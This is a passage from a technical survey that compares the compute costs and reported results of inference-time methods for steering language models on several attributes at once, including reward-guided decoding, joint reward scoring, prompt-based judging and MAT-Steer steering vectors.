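Rejection saves scoring passes but makes the base model generate more tokens. Suppose a 500-token answer has 25 segments and the base model drafts each one 2.5 times on average. Each reward model then runs about 63 times, compared with 500 in GenARM, while the base model generates 1,250 tokens. The table estimates the delay for a 70-billion-parameter base model and 8-billion-parameter reward models, counting only the time to read weights at an H100's memory bandwidth.

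| Method | Base model (s) | Each attribute (s) | Total, K = 3 (s) | Total, K = 10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 20.9 | 2.4 | 28 | 45 |
| Segments with 2.5 drafts each | 52.2 | 0.3 | 53 | 55 |

Under these assumptions, each additional attribute adds an eighth as much delay, but segment-level rejection is faster overall only with more than about 15 attributes. A higher acceptance rate would lower that number, as would a smaller base model, which would generate discarded drafts faster.

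With several attributes, a system can also score each draft segment in stages. If drafts must pass a harmlessness threshold and half of them fail, the other reward models need to score only the rest. The order of the checks affects the amount of computation but not the result, so it makes sense to start with the attribute that rejects the most drafts. However, with a threshold, unlike a weighted sum, high helpfulness can't compensate for a failed harmlessness check.

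### Scoring all candidates in one pass

An ordinary reward model reads the prompt again for every candidate. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, avoid this by placing the prompt and all N responses in one sequence, with a separator between responses. The model runs once over the sequence. A small network then converts the internal state at the end of each response into a score. Training uses the loss

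$$-\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

where $r_{\text{best}}$ is the score of the response that people ranked highest. For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

Their model has 4 billion parameters and scores answers to questions about images and videos. With four candidates, it reduced latency by a factor of up to 3.9 for videos but only about 2.0 for images. The length of the shared input explains the difference. If the prompt has $M$ tokens and each response has $L$, the number of tokens to process falls by a factor of

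$$\frac{N(M+L)}{M+NL}$$

Scoring N responses to the same prompt in one pass reduces the number of tokens processed by a factor that approaches N when the prompt is much longer than the responses, as with video. For four 500-token answers to a 100-token question, the factor is only 1.14. A conventional reward model could also get much of the saving by processing the prompt once, keeping its cache and scoring the responses as a batch.

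Scoring the responses together can improve accuracy because the model can compare them directly. When Yang and colleagues trained both designs on the same 73,000 examples, joint scoring averaged 64.8% accuracy over six benchmarks and separate scoring averaged 54.0%. With a second backbone, the averages were closer, at 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring did better on three of the six benchmarks. They tested accuracy with up to four responses, so the effect of comparing 16 or more is unknown.

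Joint scoring makes each score depend on the other candidates and their order, because a response can attend to earlier ones but not later ones. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to discourage the model from favoring particular positions. A developer who logs scores to find faults would still need to record the whole set of candidates, since the same response may score differently in another set.

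The method scores all N candidates in one pass, but each reward model still needs its own pass, so a system with ten separate reward models needs ten. A single model with one head per attribute could reduce the ten passes to one, but Yang and colleagues train theirs to produce a single overall score. They mention a concurrent method for recommendation systems, YOFO, that judges one input on several criteria in a single pass.

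### Several rewards in image generation

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Reward models can steer these steps, for example towards images that match the prompt and look attractive. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026) reduces the number of reward queries this takes, which it describes as growing exponentially with the number of reward functions. In text generation, the number grows only linearly.

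The linear and exponential estimates probably cover different tasks. Generating one image for one preference vector takes a number of queries that grows linearly with the number of reward functions, K. With 50 steps and eight sample images per step, the system queries each reward function 400 times. *Sample Reward Soups*, however, aims to cover the entire space of preferences. Trying $m$ values for each of the K − 1 independent weights gives $m^{K-1}$ combinations, so a separate search for each combination would make the number of queries grow exponentially.

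The method instead runs one search per reward function and combines the results. A search gradient estimates how to shift the image distribution $p_\mu$ towards higher rewards, using only sampled images $x_j$ and their scores:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_i(x_j)\, \nabla_\mu \log p_\mu(x_j)$$

The reward function can be a black box. At each step, the method computes a gradient for each reward and takes the weighted average of these gradients, $\sum_i \alpha_i g_i$. If all the gradients come from the same distribution, this average equals the search gradient of the weighted total reward.

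*Sample Reward Soups* saves most of its queries in the early steps, when the distributions for different rewards are still close together and sample images and their scores can serve more than one search. As the distributions move apart, sharing becomes less accurate and the averaged gradient may no longer point towards the best compromise. The system must still keep and run all K reward models, so the method mainly reduces the computation needed to generate images for many preference vectors, not for a single image.

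### Prompts in place of reward models

A language model that understands "be concise" already has some ability to judge conciseness. *Persona-judge* uses this by running the base model under two different preference prompts. One version drafts several tokens and the other checks them, and the two exchange roles after each round. If the drafting version gives a token probability $q$ and the judging version gives it $p$, the system accepts the token with probability

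$$\min(1,\; p/q)$$

After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the judging version considers more likely than the drafting version does.

This procedure comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a smaller one draft its tokens, without changing the large model's output distribution. *Persona-judge* includes a proof that its accepted tokens follow the judging version's distribution exactly. By the same proof, the drafting version's preference affects only how many tokens the system keeps before the roles change, not which tokens are likely at a given position. With ideal sampling, the method therefore alternates between two prompts rather than blending them token by token.

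The number of prompted versions stays at two however many attributes there are, and additional preferences only lengthen the prompts, so generation took only 3.5% longer with three preferences than with one. But users can't set numerical weights, and if a prompt contains ten preferences, the base model has to balance them.

The evidence that *Persona-judge* improves answers is mixed. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, it had an average reward of 0.93 with drafts of four tokens, compared with 0.87 for the base model. With other draft lengths from one to six, the average ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, and two of those lengths scored below the base model. The gain of 0.06 is smaller than the 0.07 range across those other lengths.

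In wider tests on nine preferences, GPT-4 usually rated responses from *Persona-judge* above those from direct prompting. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, *Persona-judge* won 94% of comparisons on humour but 40% on correctness. *Persona-judge* acknowledges that quality depends on how well the base model recognises preferences. A separately trained reward model can supply judgements that the base model lacks.

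*MATO* gives users numerical weights. At every token, it runs the base model once without preferences, once with all preferences in the prompt, and once for each attribute's description $c_i$. The log-ratio

$$\hat r_i(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, c_i)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

serves as the reward for attribute $i$. If the instruction to be friendly makes a token more likely, the token counts as friendly.

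The method adds up these rewards over the text so far to get $\hat R_i$, then changes the user's weights $\alpha_i$ to favour neglected attributes:

$$w_i = \frac{\alpha_i\, e^{-\hat R_i/\tau}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-\hat R_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a user requests weights of 0.8 for friendliness and 0.2 for conciseness, and the text so far has totals of 2 and 1, respectively. With $\tau = 1$, the new weights are 0.60 and 0.40. This protects conciseness but partly overrides the request. A larger $\tau$ keeps the weights closer to the request. MATO then combines the prompted distributions using these weights and strengthens the result with a short optimisation that needs no further model passes.

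MATO needs no reward-model training, but K attributes require K + 2 passes through the base model for every token and a separate cache for each attribute. The table extends the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model serving 32 conversations of 8,192 tokens. The MAVIS row assumes a value model with TinyLlama's dimensions that can handle texts of this length.

| Method | Operations per token, K = 3 (billions) | Operations per token, K = 10 (billions) | Memory, K = 3 (GB) | Memory, K = 10 (GB) |
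|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM, 8B ARMs | 188 | 300 | 377 | 729 |
| MAVIS, 1.1B value models, 40 candidates | 404 | 1,020 | 250 | 307 |
| MATO | 700 | 1,680 | 569 | 1,171 |

Running a large base model again takes much more compute than running a small reward model. MATO's approach makes more sense when the base model is small, or when users describe new attributes too often for anyone to train a reward model for each one.

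Its experiments suggest that ordinary prompting provides most of the benefit. Each of the 945 test questions came with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 34% of the base model's answers scored at least 3 on all four. Listing the preferences in the prompt raised this to 66%. MATO raised it to 73%, but required six passes per token instead of one.

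Both prompt-based methods need the base model's next-token probabilities but not its internal states. As described, neither method can use an interface that returns only text or probabilities for just a few tokens.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes the base model's internal state directly. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced MAT-Steer, which learns one vector $\theta_i$ per attribute and adds it to the internal state $h$ of a token at a chosen layer:

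$$h' = h + \sum_{i=1}^{K} G_i(h)\,\theta_i, \qquad G_i(h) = \sigma(w_i^\top h + b_i)$$

The gate $G_i$, a value between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the vector is applied. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the word "harmed" should open the gate for bias, while "the" should leave it nearly closed. The system then rescales $h'$ to the length of $h$, so that steering changes only the direction of $h$.

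Training uses examples that have or lack each quality, which needn't be paired. The main loss moves the states of undesirable examples towards the distribution of desirable ones. Other penalties keep the gates closed for text that is already good, limit how many vectors act on a token, and push the vectors towards right angles. The last penalty prevents two vectors from cancelling out directly, but it can't guarantee that their effects on the text are independent, because the layers above the intervention are non-linear and may combine them.

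For each attribute, MAT-Steer adds a gate and a vector to the model. If the model has 4,096 numbers in its internal state, these add 8,193 parameters, or 16 KB. Applying them takes about 16,000 operations per token, a millionth of what an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs. MAT-Steer also needs no extra forward pass or cache, so generation time and memory hardly change between one attribute and ten.

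Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, toxicity and bias.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| DPO fine-tuning | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| LITO, an earlier steering method | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

For written answers, MAT-Steer was trained on 500 good and 500 poor examples of each of HelpSteer's five attributes. GPT-4 gave MAT-Steer's answers a higher average score than LITO's in 55.8% of comparisons. MAT-Steer's advantage over the baselines grew with the number of attributes. The baselines include prompting, fine-tuning, merged adapters and other steering vectors, but not reward-guided decoding, so the results don't show how much quality a builder would lose by replacing GenARM with MAT-Steer.

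MAT-Steer has no preference vector, because learned gates set the strength of each attribute. An operator could multiply each $\theta_i$ by a user's weight, but training fits the gates and vectors together at full strength. Because they are trained together, adding or correcting an attribute may mean retraining the whole set, although the set is small. The vectors also depend on one model's internal states, so developers need access to those states and must learn new vectors whenever they replace the base model.
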